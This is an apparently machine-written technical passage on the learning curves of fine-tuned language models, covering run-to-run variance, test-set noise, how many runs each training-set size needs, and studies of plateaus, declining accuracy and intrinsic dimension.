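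Correcting for this noise can greatly change the estimated spread between runs. In Jordan's 1,000 runs per model on MRPC, the spread was 0.80 points in test scores but 0.21 in true accuracy for BERT-base, compared with 2.24 and 2.08 for BERT-large. The BERT-base runs were nearly equal in quality and differed mainly in which test examples they happened to get right, while the BERT-large runs differed in true accuracy.

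Jordan also gives a formula for the variance that needs no repeated runs, error/(2m) for two-class tasks. It was very accurate on 511 tasks built from an image dataset, but it relies on runs disagreeing about as often as they are wrong, and fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may agree more than that. The best BERT run on SST had an error of 4.9% on 873 validation examples, so the formula predicts a spread of at least 0.53 points, but the measured spread was 0.28, which is why counting actual disagreements is safer.

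Because of test-set noise, a well-known ranking of the sources of variation is not good evidence that the choice of training examples matters more than the seed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, changed one source at a time over 200 runs each on five tasks, including BERT on RTE and SST. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the data order. However, each resampling changed the test examples as well as the training examples. The resulting spread closely matched what a finite test set would produce by itself, which is how Bouthillier and colleagues explain it.

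### Why the spread should fall as data grows

A few unusual examples noticeably affect what a model learns from 50 training examples, but hardly matter among 5,000. If a training set's effect on the score is roughly the average of its examples' effects, the variance due to the choice of examples is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The spread is then proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data would halve it. This is only a rough expectation, because a neural network does not simply average its examples.

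Test-set noise usually falls too, because more accurate models tend to disagree on fewer examples. Halving d cuts this part of the spread by about 30%. With a fixed number of epochs, failed runs also become rarer as n grows.

### Overlapping subsets make the spread look too small

Subsets drawn from a fixed pool of N labelled examples overlap more as n approaches N, which makes their scores agree too closely.

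The size of this artefact follows from the same averaging assumption. Let v be the variance of the individual examples' effects. With an unlimited supply of examples, the variance of their average is v/n. Two random subsets of size n from a pool of N share n²/N examples on average, and the shared examples push both scores in the same direction, which gives the two scores a covariance of v/N. The variance visible between subsets is what remains:

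v/n − v/N = (v/n) × (1 − n/N)

The visible spread is therefore only √(1 − n/N) times the true spread. The table shows this for an invented pool of 1,000 examples, where the true spread due to the examples is 4 points at n = 50 and falls as 1/√n.

| Examples (n) | Share of the pool | True spread | Visible spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
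| 400 | 40% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 800 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.9 | 0 |

Someone who collected a fresh set of 1,000 examples should expect their score to differ by about 0.9 points because of the choice of examples alone. In a plot of the last column, this choice would wrongly appear to stop mattering at 1,000.

When the training sample is no more than about a tenth of the pool, the error is at most about 5% and is safe to ignore. Between a tenth and a half, dividing by √(1 − n/N) is a reasonable correction. It applies only to the variation caused by the examples, so the experimenter should first remove the variation due to the seed, which overlap does not affect. Near the full pool, the correction divides a small, noisy number by another small number, so the result is unreliable. *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* found a related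 problem in brain imaging. Estimated error rates had large biases when samples drawn with replacement approached the size of the full dataset, and the bias largely disappeared when the samples were no more than 10% of it.

### Spreads across different tasks

The 2,100 BERT runs made researchers take run-to-run variation seriously, but they are weaker evidence about how the spread depends on the amount of training data.

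| Task | Training examples | Steps in 3 epochs | Metric | Score from guessing | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 470 | Accuracy | 0.53 | 0.069 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 690 | Average of accuracy and F1 | 0.75 | 0.061 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 1,600 | Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.101 |
| SST | 67,000 | 12,600 | Accuracy | 0.51 | 0.0028 |

SST, the largest task, has by far the smallest spread, but among the other three, spread does not consistently shrink as the task gets larger. CoLA has more than three times as many examples as RTE but a larger spread, partly because of its metric. A failed run scores 0 on CoLA and a good one about 0.6, so a failure rate of just 3% would give a spread of about 0.10. On MRPC, guessing scores 0.75, so about a third of runs would have to fail, with the rest scoring near 0.88, to give a spread of 0.061. Some runs failed on each of the three smaller tasks.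 SST runs also had 8 to 27 times as many training steps as runs on those tasks.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks, which had between 250 and 363,846 training examples. They found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between training-set size and spread. They call their measure of spread "variance", but its formula contains a square root, so the numbers are standard deviations. The 18.22 they report for one task is therefore a spread of about 18 points, not the 4.3 points it would be if 18.22 were a variance.

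Three of the 13 tasks have spreads above 12 points, and at least one of these looks like a training failure. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, the average recall was 68.2 with a spread of 38.2. Four runs near 85 and one at zero would produce almost exactly these figures, which suggests that one run never gave the positive answer. RTE appears twice because it belongs to both benchmark collections. One version has 2,490 training examples and a spread of 0.47 points, while the other has 2,500 examples and a spread of 18.22. The amount of data cannot explain that difference, but the training recipe might, since the learning rate was twice as high for the version with the larger spread.

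Ordinary correlation gives such extreme values a lot of weight. Across the 13 tasks, the rank correlation between dataset size and spread is about −0.60, which indicates a much clearer tendency for larger datasets to have smaller spreads.

Even that tendency comes partly from the test set. Zhou and colleagues report how often pairs of runs gave the same answer, so we can use the formula d/(2m) to calculate how much spread the test set alone would cause. The table covers the five two-class tasks from the first collection that they scored by accuracy. In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

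| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Pairs of runs disagree on | Spread expected from the test set alone | Measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 7.2% | 1.14 | 0.47 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 7.8% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| SST | 67,349 | 872 | 1.9% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

On MRPC, QNLI and QQP, the limited size of the test set accounts for essentially all the measured spread. This explanation fits RTE and SST less well, though a spread from five runs is a rough estimate. The tasks with the most training data also have the most test data, so QQP would look more stable than MRPC even if its models differed just as much in quality. To find out how the spread changes with n, it is therefore better to vary n within one task than to compare tasks of different sizes.

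Zhou and colleagues also looked for a seed that did well on every task. None of the seeds they tried did so consistently, including 42, which many programmers use by habit and some believe is lucky.

### Spread within one task

The best evidence that the spread falls as training data increases comes from Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on eight classification tasks, with training sets that grew exponentially from one example per class, in most cases up to all the training data. They ran every setting 100 times, each with a new seed that changed the split into training, validation and test data (60%, 20% and 20%), the training subset, the initial weights, the data order and the dropout pattern.

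The spread was large with few examples and almost disappeared once the models trained on more than about 60% of the data. It was then smaller than the spread of the general models that Pecher and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning. Those models answered deterministically, so almost all their variation must have come from redrawing the test examples.

Overlap between training sets explains only a little of this fall. Every repeat redrew the whole split, so even the full training set was a different random 60% of the dataset each time. The measured variance was therefore about 40% of the true value, and the measured spread about 63%. At 60% of the training set, which is 36% of the dataset, the measured spread was about 80% of the true one.

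The design cannot show how much of the spread came from the seed and how much from the examples or the test set. Short training may also have contributed to the high spread at the smallest sizes. Pecher and colleagues allowed at most 10 epochs and started with batches of four, so a run on 10 examples had no more than 30 steps. RoBERTa, the larger of the two models, varied more than BERT when data was scarce and less when it was plentiful, so a larger model does not necessarily give steadier results on a small dataset.

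### When more data does not reduce the spread

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) give a counterexample from speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned a speech-to-text model using LoRA and a trainable component that connects the audio to the language model. Their main measure was a fairness gap, the difference in word error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups of speakers divided by the overall error rate. The spread of this gap across seeds rose 1.37-fold when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings.

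The seed affected results less at 960 hours, but only slightly less on the main measure. The smallest difference between two single runs that would exceed seed noise fell from 0.30 to 0.28. The extra 500 hours came from a different, more varied part of the collection, so the improvement may be due as much to variety as to volume. Training for three epochs instead of one made the spread about 1.2 times as large. Every run started from the same released weights, so the seed did not affect initialization. Turning dropout off left 78% of the spread on the main measure, which suggests that data order was the main cause.

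Across six seeds, the word error rate differed by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from a different source. The seed with the best result on the held-out recordings had the worst result on Common Voice. Expanding the test set for comparing accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings cut the uncertainty due to the test recordings by a factor of nine but reduced the seed spread only from 1.27 to 1.22.

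Jordan found a milder version of this with 1,000 image classifiers. Their true accuracy had an estimated spread of 0.034 points on images like the training data and 0.257 points on sketches. Neither experiment used text classification, but the same probably applies there. If the labelled examples come from one source and the model will be used on another, a small spread on the usual test set is weak evidence of a small spread in use, so the test set should include examples from the second source.

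### How many runs each size needs

The number of runs depends on the spread σ and on the smallest difference Δ worth detecting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, write out the standard formula for comparing two averages:

runs per size = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ/Δ)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a difference of size Δ if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. These values give about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

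| Spread of single runs | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 point | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 points | 252 | 63 | 16 |
| 4 points | 1,005 | 252 | 63 |

Detecting a one-point difference takes about 63 runs at each size if the spread is 2 points, and about 4 if it is 0.5. The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats the spread as known. If the experimenter has to estimate a spread of 0.5 points from the same runs, a t-test needs five or six runs instead of four.

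On the steep part of a learning curve, two or three runs per size are usually enough. A rise from 80% to 86% is visible with that many runs even if the spread is 2 points. Near the plateau, the gains are small, so detecting them takes either a small spread or many runs. If the spread is 2 points at the smaller of two sizes and 0.5 at the larger, detecting a one-point difference takes 34 runs at each size. Using 40 runs at the smaller size and 10 at the larger gives the same precision with 50 runs in total instead of 68.

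Nested subsets can reduce the number of runs further. Two sizes taken from the same shuffle and scored on the same test set share some of their random variation, so the experimenter can take the difference within each shuffle. Detecting a difference of Δ then takes 7.85 × (s/Δ)² shuffles, where s is the spread of these within-shuffle differences. If s is 1.5 points, detecting a one-point difference takes 18 shuffles (36 runs), compared with 126 runs when the two sizes have unrelated subsets and a spread of 2 points each.

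A few runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA to train a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The difference between the best and worst run was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured between single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would have taken about 11 runs per version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40.

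With five runs, the true spread can plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With 10 runs the range is 0.7 to 1.8 times, and with 100 it is 0.9 to 1.2 times. These ranges assume that scores follow a bell curve, so they are too narrow when some runs fail.

Showing that the spread falls with n therefore takes more runs than many studies use. If four times as much data halves the spread, detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 18 runs at each size. With five runs per size, the measured spreads would have to differ by a factor of more than three to be significant at the 5% level. Pecher and colleagues ran enough repeats (100) to detect such a drop, but the experiments with three or five seeds did not.

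Adding runs also helps less if they all share something that the experimenter never changes. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average of K runs as

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

where ρ is the correlation between runs that comes from the shared element, such as one fixed subset or one choice of learning rate. The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With σ = 2 points and ρ = 0.3, the average stays uncertain by about 1.1 points however many runs it includes. They also repeated the search for training settings 20 times on each task, and found that the search alone caused about as much variance as the initial weights did.

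For BERT on RTE, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was no more reliable than averaging two runs that varied everything, including the hyperparameter search. On most tasks, varying everything except the search was much more reliable than varying only the initial weights. It took 21 hours of computing for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when the search varied too.

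## Reading measured curves across tasks and models

Most published learning curves cover one or two tasks, each with its own model and recipe. If two such curves differ, it is hard to tell whether the tasks or the set-ups caused the difference. Je and Raffel used the same model and recipe for all 30 of their tasks, which range from medicine, law and banking to general language understanding.

### Thirty tasks with one recipe

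Raw accuracies are awkward to compare because every task starts and ends at a different level. Je and Raffel therefore rescaled each curve:

scaled score = (accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / (ceiling − zero-shot accuracy)

The ceiling is either estimated human accuracy or the model's best accuracy with up to 5,000 examples, whichever is higher. On the object-counting task, zero-shot accuracy is 25% and the ceiling is 97%, so an accuracy of 61%, halfway between them, becomes 0.5.

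The table shows nine of the 30 tasks, ordered by the area under the scaled curve. A larger area means the model learned the task from fewer examples.

| Task | What the model has to do | Zero-shot | Best after fine-tuning | Ceiling | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 85% | 90% | 90% | 0.165 |
| ANLI | Judge whether one text implies another (deliberately hard cases) | 39% | 74% | 92% | 0.184 |
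| Formal fallacies | Judge whether an argument is valid | 48% | 99% | 99% | 0.245 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 65% | 90% | 0.382 |
| Digits in text characters | Identify the digit | 9% | 94% | 98% | 0.397 |
| Banking77 | Sort bank customers' queries into 77 types | 33% | 93% | 93% | 0.434 |
| Object counting | Count objects in a description | 25% | 97% | 97% | 0.523 |
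| Circa | Interpret indirect answers to questions | 11% | 91% | 92% | 0.671 |
| Temporal sequences | Draw conclusions from a series of events | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.770 |

Accuracy rose late on the tasks at the top of the table, while the tasks at the bottom had made most of their gain by 50 examples. Zero-shot accuracy poorly predicts which kind a task will be. Its rank correlation with the area was only −0.31. For example, a task of tracking objects as people swap them had a zero-shot accuracy of 20% but an area of 0.256, a third of that for temporal sequences.

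Je and Raffel also report averages over the 30 tasks. They label these averages raw accuracy, but the numbers match the average gain over zero-shot in their list of tasks, so the table shows them as gains.

| Examples | Average gain over zero-shot | Share of the gain at 5,000 | Gain per 100 added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.5 points | 38% | 31 points |
| 100 | 18.0 | 44% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 23.3 | 57% | 5.3 |
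| 500 | 32.2 | 78% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 36.0 | 87% | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 40.0 | 97% | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 41.2 | 100% | 0.05 |

The average was only 0.3 points higher at 10,000 examples than at 5,000, although just half of the tasks had that much data. The gain per label hardly changes between 50 and 200 examples, which an inverse power law would not predict. This is probably because the late tasks start to rise while the early ones flatten. Few tasks look like this average, so it is a poor guide to a new task.

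Je and Raffel say that accuracy on MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, stayed below about 75% of the human level even with 10,000 training examples. Their list of tasks agrees for MMLU, where the best accuracy is 65% against a human 90%, or 72% of the human level. For MedMCQA, the list gives 79% against 90%, or 88% of the human level, so either one of the two statements is wrong or they refer to different runs.

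How flat a curve is also depends on the model. When Je and Raffel repeated the experiment with two other openly available models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, fine-tuning did not improve on the zero-shot score for some tasks.

### The area under the scaled curve

Je and Raffel call the area a task's data efficiency and define it as the average scaled score over all training-set sizes up to N = 5,000:

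area = (1/N) × Σ f(n), for n from 0 to N

Here f(n) is the scaled score with n examples. An area near 1 means the model reaches its ceiling with very few examples, while an area near 0 means the score barely moves until n is close to 5,000.

That is the definition, but the reported areas come from curves with n on a logarithmic axis, because scores change most at small sizes. The table gives both versions of the area for two invented tasks, with the zero-shot score placed at n = 1 on the logarithmic axis and straight lines between the points.

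| Invented task | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | Area, ordinary axis | Area, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

On an ordinary axis, four fifths of the width lies above 1,000 examples, so both tasks look efficient. The logarithmic axis separates them, but 46% of its width covers the range below 50 examples, where nobody took measurements. By the same calculation, a task that reached its ceiling at 50 examples would have an area of 0.77, and no task measured at these sizes could have a larger one unless its score fell later. Temporal sequences has an area of exactly 0.770. The reported areas therefore seem to range from about 0.04 to 0.77, so 0.5 is well above the middle.

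A low area can also have different causes. The model learned to spot formal fallacies almost perfectly, but only late. On ANLI it had covered 66% of the distance from zero-shot to human accuracy by the end, so the area would be low even if the curve had flattened early. On BoolQ, zero-shot and human accuracy are only five points apart. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter also needs the zero-shot score, the best score and the ceiling.

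### One seed per point, and no falling curves

Each point on the plotted curves comes from one run with one random sample of examples. Je and Raffel repeated the runs with two more seeds, and the new scores differed from the old by a median of 2.8 points at 50 examples and about 1 point at 5,000. The typical area hardly changed (−0.006 for one seed and −0.017 for the other), but even the zero-shot accuracies differed by a median of 2.6 points. A difference of that size is unimportant for a task such as digit recognition, which gained 85 points, but for BoolQ it is half of its entire range, so the evidence that BoolQ is the least data-efficient task is weak.

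When a score fell as the data grew, Je and Raffel replaced it with the best score at any smaller size. They argue that nobody would use the worse model, since one can always train on fewer examples. This is sensible for planning a budget, but it biases the curve upwards. Suppose that a task has levelled off by 1,000 examples and single runs have a spread of 2 points. The best of the three runs at 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 will be about 1.7 points above the true level on average, so the plotted curve will appear to keep rising gently. The rule also removes every decline from the plots. Je and Raffel say that declines were rare, but readers cannot tell from the curves how rare or how large they were.

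The ceiling has a similar problem. On 15 of the 30 tasks, it equals the best accuracy the fine-tuned model reached, so the scaled curve ends at 1 whether or not more data would have helped. For the three tasks with fewer than 2,500 examples, Je and Raffel assumed that the score at the largest available size would hold up to 5,000 examples. This assumption is harmless for temporal sequences, where the model got everything right, but less safe for RTE, where the model had reached 88% with about 2,200 examples and the ceiling was 94%.

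### Plateaus at 300 and 9,500 examples

In other recent experiments, learning curves flatten at very different training set sizes. In *SFT-TA*, where the model learns to find themes in interviews with parents of children with a heart condition, the curve flattens near 300 examples. It flattens around 9,500 in *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026), where the model reads a formal description of how programs exchange messages and writes alternative versions that can safely replace it.

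The 300 examples in *SFT-TA* contain little independent information because they came from only ten themes written by human analysts, each paraphrased many times by language models. A larger set of this kind mostly adds rewordings, so an early plateau is unsurprising, and 300 interviews with 300 different themes might give a different curve. The test is also too coarse to detect small gains after 300 examples. The score is the share of 100 paired comparisons that the fine-tuned model won, with GPT-4o as the judge, and its standard error is 4.6 points at a win rate of 70%.

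Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model on only three dataset sizes: 602, 9,500 and 10,800 pairs of original and replacement protocols. The share of grammatical outputs that were also valid replacements rose from 9.7% without fine-tuning to 31.2% with 602 pairs. It roughly doubled with 9,500 pairs, then changed by about one percentage point with 10,800. They conclude that performance saturates around 9,500 pairs.

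The data support a weaker conclusion, that a plateau could begin anywhere between 602 and 9,500 pairs, because no sizes in between were tested. There may also be no plateau. A power law with no floor, drawn through the results at 602 and 9,500, has an exponent of about 0.2 and predicts a gain of one point from 9,500 to 10,800, because that step adds only 14% more data. The measured change is about that small, and every run used the same seed. Doubling the data would have tested this properly. As with the themes, the pairs are not independent, because all 10,800 come from 704 original protocols.

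So both numbers depend on how the examples were made and which sizes the experimenters tried, not just on the task, and a reader can't assume they will hold for a new project.

### Gains beyond 5,000 examples

O'Neill and colleagues measured the curve from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, a range most experiments don't cover. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on two customer datasets, "leasing" and "security". Tripling the number of fresh examples lowered validation loss in all six combinations of model and dataset. Loss fell by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security, and these reductions were nearly the same at all three model sizes.

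How much the loss fell therefore depended mostly on the dataset, though two datasets are too few to establish a rule. If the loss had no floor, these reductions would correspond to exponents of about 0.20 and 0.08. Halving the loss would then take about 30 times as much data for leasing and thousands of times as much for security.

Each run passed over its data once in batches of eight, so tripling the data also tripled the number of steps, from 625 to 1,875. O'Neill and colleagues checked whether the extra steps explain the gain. In 12 comparisons, they replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fresh data from a set of 10,000, keeping the total number of examples processed the same. Fresh data gave a lower loss every time, by 16% on average.

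This does not contradict the plateaus that Je and Raffel found. O'Neill and colleagues plotted loss, not accuracy, and their customer tasks require long outputs, while most of the 30 tasks need only a label or a short answer. The customer data were also unusually clean, because every training example had passed the customer's own evaluation for the task, so wrong labels would have done little to raise the floor.

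### A curve that peaks at 240 examples

Accuracy can fall as training data grows. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models on closed-book question answering, which means answering factual questions from memory, such as where a place is located. Accuracy rose as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then fell. With 1,920 examples it was up to 14% lower than with 240, and with all the available data it was close to its lowest.

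Before training, Ye and colleagues prompted the pretrained model many times for each fact and sorted the facts into five groups by how often it answered correctly, from never to more than three quarters of the time. They drew each training set from a single group. They sorted the test facts in the same way, and the score is the average of the accuracies on the five test groups.

The 14% figure comes from comparing 240 partly known facts with 1,920 facts that the model never got right, so the two sets differ in both size and kind. The table gives a like-for-like comparison for Llama 3 8B.

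| Training facts the model got right beforehand | Score with 240 | Score with 1,920 | Change | Change on topics absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.33 | 44.96 | −10.4 | −3.0 |
| Up to a quarter of the time | 57.96 | 52.43 | −5.5 | +0.7 |
| A quarter to a half | 59.32 | 58.80 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| A half to three quarters | 59.12 | 57.70 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| More than three quarters | 53.97 | 55.22 | +1.3 | +1.0 |

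The fall is large only when the training facts were unknown or barely known to the model. Scores at 1,920 examples varied by roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points between training sets, so the changes in the last three rows may be noise. Ye and colleagues write that 240 examples is best whatever the training data, but their results for well-known facts do not support this. They also note that the best number depends on the model and the training settings.

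The test facts do not appear in the training set, and after training on 1,920 examples Llama 3 8B gave the right answer for fewer than 2% of the test facts it had never known. Training could therefore teach it only the form of the answer and how to retrieve what it already knew. A couple of hundred examples are apparently enough for that. On most of Je and Raffel's tasks, by contrast, a model can learn something about how to do the task from each example.

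### Facts, passes or steps

Repeated passes over the data cannot explain the decline, because every run made only one. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also provides evidence against this explanation. In that paper, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on unknown facts for 1, 3, 5 or 20 epochs. It could answer about half of the questions about those facts after three epochs and more than 95% after 20 epochs, but the harm to its other answers followed the same pattern throughout.

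The number of steps is harder to rule out. With one epoch and batches of eight, 240 examples give 30 steps and 1,920 examples give 240 steps. A model that takes more steps moves further from its pretrained weights, whatever examples it trains on. Ye and colleagues found that the model's predicted answers drifted further from those of the pretrained model as the data grew beyond 240 examples, and that accuracy fell as they drifted.

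They also tried to undo the drift by resetting the weights with the largest relative change to their pretrained values after training. For the model trained on 1,920 never-known facts, resetting 20% of the weights raised the score from 45.0 to 54.8, close to the 55.3 of the model trained on 240. Resetting also helped the 240-example model, and the gap between the two models' best versions was 4.3 points, down from 10.4 before resetting. Drift in a minority of weights therefore accounts for much of the decline, but this does not show whether the extra steps or the unfamiliar facts caused the drift.

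The facts clearly matter, since runs with the same number of steps declined by very different amounts. Testing whether steps matter too would require a comparison that Ye and colleagues did not make, such as 240 facts for eight epochs against 1,920 facts for one, which both take 240 steps. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a useful control. It trains one model on half known and half unknown facts and another only on known facts, then tests both on known facts kept out of training. Its learning rate was a compromise between learning the unknown facts quickly and causing few hallucinations, which suggests that the training recipe affects how much harm fine-tuning does.

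The practical risk is probably small when labelling data for a classifier, but it is larger when training a model to answer from memory, especially about facts it has never seen.

### How the metric and the baseline change the picture

A curve's shape depends on what its vertical axis measures. Li and colleagues, for example, scored the same fine-tuned models with and without a filter that discards invalid protocols as the model writes them.

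| Training pairs | Valid outputs without the filter | Valid outputs with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 602 | 31% | 85–90% |
| 9,500 | about 62% | 98% |
| 10,800 | 60% | 99% |

The curve is steep without the filter and nearly flat with it, but a plot of errors gives the opposite impression. From 602 to 10,800 pairs, the share of invalid outputs fell by a factor of 1.7 without the filter and at least 12 with it. Both versions are correct, but the filtered one is less informative about what the model learned, because the filter's final check uses much the same procedure as the scoring.

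The way scores are averaged can also change a comparison. Ye and colleagues gave each of their five groups of test facts equal weight, although the best-known group holds under 10% of the test questions and the barely known group holds 38%. With 1,920 examples, training on barely known facts ranks fourth of the five options under this equal weighting, with a score of 52.7. Weighting the groups by their number of questions lowers all the scores and moves training on barely known facts to second place, at 42.2.

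Learning curves that plot loss can rank different models in the wrong order of quality. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with better judged quality as long as the model, dataset and training method stayed the same, but this relationship did not hold across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size on some of the tasks, but judges rated them lower.

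The starting point matters just as much. Je and Raffel scored answers by exact match, so a right answer in the wrong form counted as wrong. Zero-shot accuracy on RTE was 26%, although always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Suppose 50 examples raised accuracy to 70%. The model would have covered 65% of the distance to the ceiling of 94% if measured from the zero-shot score, but 45% if measured from 50%. Some of the early gain would come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

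Comparison with a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can change how a learning curve is interpreted. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) trained the output layers of several pretrained models on reasoning tasks, usually with 62 to 4,000 examples. In one task, the model reads a sentence with two ages and fills in "younger" or "older". They summarised each curve by its highest accuracy and by an average that gives more weight to small sizes. This average was a forerunner of Je and Raffel's area measure.

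RoBERTa-large and a version of BERT-large both reached 100% accuracy on the age task. RoBERTa started at 98% before fine-tuning and had a weighted average of 98% over its learning curve, while BERT started at 70% and had a weighted average of 82%. Talmor and colleagues then reduced each input to two numbers with a blank between them and replaced the answers with nonsense words. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by a weighted average of 51 points, but BERT's fell by only 15. So BERT learned much of the task during fine-tuning, with little help from its pretrained knowledge of language, which its learning curve alone would not have shown.

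## Why the first examples help most

A network trained from scratch has to learn both how to read text and how the text relates to the labels. A pretrained network has already learned most of how to read, so it mainly has to learn from the fine-tuning examples which of the patterns it can detect matter for the task and what form its answers should take. A few dozen or a few hundred examples are often enough for that, which is the usual explanation for the steep start of the curve. Experiments support parts of this explanation, and other parts are still conjecture.

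### Choosing among existing features

A feature is a property of a text that the network's internal numbers encode, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that have a feature also use it. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the released RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned the models on sentences for which two rules gave the same labels. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had the word "the" before "a". Each test sentence followed only one of the rules, so the models' answers showed which rule each had adopted.

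Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fitted the training data, so they did represent the grammatical feature. When both rules fitted, they tended to rely on the superficial one. Only RoBERTa-base used the grammatical rule with some regularity. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule fitted. In general, models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the grammatical rule. This is direct evidence that pretraining reduces the number of examples needed to pick the right feature, though the study used template-generated sentences and artificial tasks.

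Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how little information a pretrained model needs to adapt to a task by looking for the shortest computer program that reaches a given score using the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or LoRA weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, from below 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, only about six points more, and much longer programs did hardly better.

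These program lengths can't be converted into numbers of labels. When a program contained LoRA weights, Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted the bits in the weights but not the examples used to train them, so a short program can depend on a lot of labelled data.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism. It studies a network simple enough to analyse mathematically, in which each input has its own weights. With few examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and training settles on the one with the lowest total penalty. Pretraining can lower the penalty on inputs that mattered in the earlier task. If the new task depends on the same inputs, it then takes fewer examples to find them. The size of the effect depends on the initial weights, and for some initial weights pretraining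 has no influence. The paper tests the role of the initial weights only on image classifiers and on transformers trained on modular arithmetic, so the mechanism remains conjecture for language models.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning really needs. In place of a model's D weights, they allowed only d adjustable numbers, with d much smaller than D:

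θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, θ_d is a list of d numbers that all start at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that turns those d numbers into a change to all D weights. Adjusting one of the d numbers moves the weights along one random direction. A version that worked better also used a few of the d numbers to scale the change separately in each layer.

They measured a task's intrinsic dimension as follows:

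1. Fine-tune all the weights and record the score.
2. Fine-tune again with many values of d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates for each.
3. Take the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from step 1. If full fine-tuning gives 85%, the target is 76.5%.

The table shows the results, called d90, for the version with layer scaling.

| Model | MRPC (3,700 examples) | QQP (363,000 examples) |
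|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

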